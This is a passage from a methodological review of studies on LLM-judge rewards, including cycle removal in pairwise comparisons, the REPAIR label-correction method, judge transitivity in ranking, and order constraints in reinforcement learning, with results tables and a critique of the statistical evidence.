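Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test of cycle removal. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a related method, GSPO, on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They varied how the judge's verdicts were converted into rewards and ran each version with five seeds. The table gives results on Arena-Hard, with the standard deviation across runs.

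| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| Win rate in pairwise comparisons | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo ratings from the same comparisons | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| Wins minus losses after cycle removal | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

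Elo, the rating system used in chess, raises a player's rating more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, so the test did not simply reuse the training judge's verdicts, although the two models may share biases.

Training with cycle removal clearly improved on the original models, but its lead over the best alternative is much less certain. For Qwen3-14B, it leads Elo by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval about −0.7 to 2.5). For Qwen3-8B, it leads the win rate by 0.6 points (−0.7 to 1.9).

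Cycle removal also came first on most of the other measures. It had the highest scores for both models on code and on both turns of MT-Bench, a test of conversations. It did less well on mathematics, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 46.2 to 46.0 after training.

### The closest on/off test

The win rate and Elo differ from the new method in more than cycle removal. HodgeRank, which Liu and colleagues also tested, provides a closer comparison. When a judge compares every pair, the least-squares solution gives each of G answers the score

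(wins − losses) / G

GRPO divides scores by their spread, so dividing them all by G makes no difference. HodgeRank therefore gives the same training signal as the new method would without cycle removal.

In the rice example with the mistaken comparison of D over A, HodgeRank gives A and B a score of 0.25 and C and D a score of −0.25. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If cycle removal deletes the mistaken comparison, the rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2, with advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Both methods give the two safe answers positive advantages, but only cycle removal ranks A above B.

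For Qwen3-14B, HodgeRank scored 52.5 ± 1.0 and cycle removal scored 52.9 ± 1.1. The difference of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 1.9, so the result doesn't establish whether removing cycles helped. Detecting a real difference of 0.4 with 80% probability would take about 108 runs of each version if scores varied this much between runs.

The effect should be small, because only 6.7% of this judge's groups of four answers contained a cycle. In the other groups the algorithm deletes nothing, so both versions give the same rewards. A more sensitive test would use prompts on which the judge often produces cycles, since the other prompts only add noise to the comparison.

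Comparing win rate with HodgeRank also indicates how noisy the results are. Without ties, an answer's win rate rises linearly with its wins minus losses, so it should train a model as HodgeRank does. Win rate scored 51.6 and HodgeRank 52.5. Either the treatment of ties matters or chance alone can produce a gap of 0.9, more than twice the apparent benefit of removing cycles.

Liu and colleagues also ran a control that deleted a random arrow from each cycle. It scored 51.6 ± 0.9, 1.3 below their method. The choice of arrow may therefore matter, but the interval for the difference, about −0.2 to 2.8, includes zero.

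The Rank Centrality baseline may not have worked as intended. It scores each answer by how often a random walk between answers visits it. The walk should move from losers to winners, but the published pseudocode moves from winners to losers, so it gives the highest reward to losing answers. If the program had the same error, its result of 49.9 is weak evidence against the method.

### Other prompts and judges

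Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B with four judge prompts. The accuracy column gives the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the answer people preferred.

| Prompt | Cycle rate | Judge's accuracy | Win rate | Elo | Cycle removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
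| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 50.6 | 52.9 |

Cycle removal did best with every prompt. Its average lead over the win rate was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.9 if the runs are independent. This average is better evidence than any single comparison. The lead was smallest with P4, which produced the fewest cycles, as we would expect if removing cycles caused the improvement, but four prompts are too few to establish a trend. The table also has no column for HodgeRank, so part of the lead could come from counting wins minus losses.

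The least accurate judge prompt trained the best policies, as measured by win rate and Elo. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stability matters as well as accuracy. But cycle rate, accuracy and ties vary together across these prompts, so four results aren't enough to separate their effects.

The two tables also disagree. The main results are supposed to use P2, but all three methods score 1.0 or 1.1 points lower in the P2 row here. The methods rank in the same order, so the conclusion about which is best doesn't change, but the unexplained shift is larger than most of the differences under study.

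Liu and colleagues report that cycle removal also beat the win rate with groups of four to seven answers and with three different judges, by the widest margin when the judge was weak. The gap over a trained reward model was larger, at 52.5 against 50.0 for Qwen3-8B, but the reward model was a smaller and different source of feedback. With the same judge and no cycle removal, the win rate had already reached 51.9.

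### Repairing human comparisons

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested whether consistent data produce a better judge. They took 14,800 human comparisons between summaries, flipped 10% of them at random and then tried to repair the damage with a method called REPAIR. It ranks the summaries of each document by

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons

It then replaces the original comparisons with those implied by the ranking. This more than doubled the data, to 30,900 comparisons, and removed every cycle.

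The method can lose other information when it fixes a mistake. In the rice example with D wrongly placed over A, the ranking correctly puts A over D but ties A with B and C with D.

Liu, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on each dataset and tested it on 200 documents.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
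| Flipped labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired labels | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired labels plus opposite questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Even without any repair, training on the flipped labels improved agreement with people by 6 points and transitivity by almost 11. The trained model was more transitive than its training data, at 91.9% against 87.6%, so it had not learned all of the noise added to the labels.

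REPAIR made the model more consistent but didn't make it agree more with people, even though the conditions favoured the method. The planted errors were random, the kind a ranking corrects most easily, and the repaired dataset was twice as large. The extra data may also explain some of the gain in consistency.

The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the test documents had about six comparisons each, like the training documents, every agreement figure has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. Training a model on the original labels, before any were flipped, would also help. If that model reached only 70% too, the flipped labels had done little harm and the repair had nothing to recover.

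The last row shows that training can improve one kind of consistency without improving accuracy. Adding opposite questions raised negation invariance by 27 points, while agreement with people fell slightly. A developer who needs a judge to handle both a question and its opposite might accept that drop.

### Does a consistent judge produce better rankings?

Consistency could matter more when an algorithm relies on it. Liu, Guo and colleagues used five language models to make the comparisons in a sorting algorithm called PairS. Like other sorting methods, PairS needs fewer comparisons because it assumes transitivity. They measured how closely each final ranking of summaries matched the human ranking, using a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

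| Model | Agreement with people on pairs | Transitivity | Match with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 27.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3 | 82.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 37.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 38.9 |

Across the five models, ranking quality has a correlation of 0.98 with pairwise accuracy and 0.03 with transitivity. Mistral-7B was the second most transitive model and produced the worst ranking. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that transitivity improves the ranking. The paper bases that conclusion on Phi-3-mini, which ranked slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo despite being less accurate on pairs.

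Five models are too few to show that transitivity has no effect when accuracy is equal. They are also off-the-shelf models that differ in many ways, and none was trained with REPAIR. A direct test would run the sorting algorithm with the Llama-3-8B models trained on flipped and repaired labels.

The experiment does show that commutativity can save computation, even when it doesn't make a judge more accurate. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results improved every ranking, but it doubles the number of questions. The improvement was only 1.2 for Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts changed least when the items swapped places, and 3.5 for Mistral-7B, whose verdicts changed much more often.

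### Order constraints in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues evaluate GCR-RL by the reward a trained agent collects. This is a good outcome measure because the environment sets the reward, regardless of how the learner orders its own values. They also measure how quickly the agent learns and how much the results vary between seeds.

Their tasks include grid worlds with mirror symmetry, a task where the buttons change meaning between episodes, Atari games, and a chain of states with deliberately added loops. They report that GCR-RL learns more steadily and from less experience than strong existing methods.

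The full method also learns symmetries, so better results in a symmetrical grid world may not be due to the order constraint. To isolate the constraint's effect, a developer can compare the full method with a version that sets the constraint's weight λ_ord to zero and keeps everything else the same, including the symmetry terms. Comparing the full method with a different algorithm can't isolate this effect.

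The chain with planted loops is the task most relevant to enforcing order, and the one most favourable to the method. It can show that the method handles loops when they exist, but not how often loops cause problems in ordinary tasks. The chain is small enough for a developer to check the learned arrows against the true values. If the agent improves while many arrows are wrong, something other than the order is probably helping.

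Random ordering constraints would be a useful control, because any penalty that pulls values closer together can reduce fluctuations, even if the order it enforces is meaningless. Low variation between seeds also doesn't prove that behaviour improved. An agent that collects a reward of 5 in every run is more stable than one that collects 6, 8, 9 and 7, but it earns less in every run.

### What each comparison isolates

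The gains below are in each study's own units, so their sizes are not comparable across studies.

| Comparison | Change in outcome | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: full POISE recipe against raw labels | +0.87 accuracy | Dropped scores, edited scores and a reinforcement stage |
| Wang and colleagues: conflicting scores dropped against raw labels | −0.50 accuracy | 5,945 fewer scores |
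| Wang and colleagues: averaging against no averaging | +0.61 accuracy | Averaging alone, on one trained model |
| Wang and colleagues: videos trained with POISE model against RoboReward | 69% wins | The whole reward model and its training data |
| Liu and colleagues: cycle removal against Elo | +0.9 on Arena-Hard | Cycle removal and the rating formula |
| Liu and colleagues: cycle removal against HodgeRank | +0.4 on Arena-Hard | Cycle removal alone |
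| Liu, Guo and colleagues: repaired against flipped labels | −0.2 agreement with people | The repair and twice as much data |
| Zhang and colleagues: GCR-RL against other learners | Faster and steadier learning reported | Order constraints, learned symmetries and the base algorithm |
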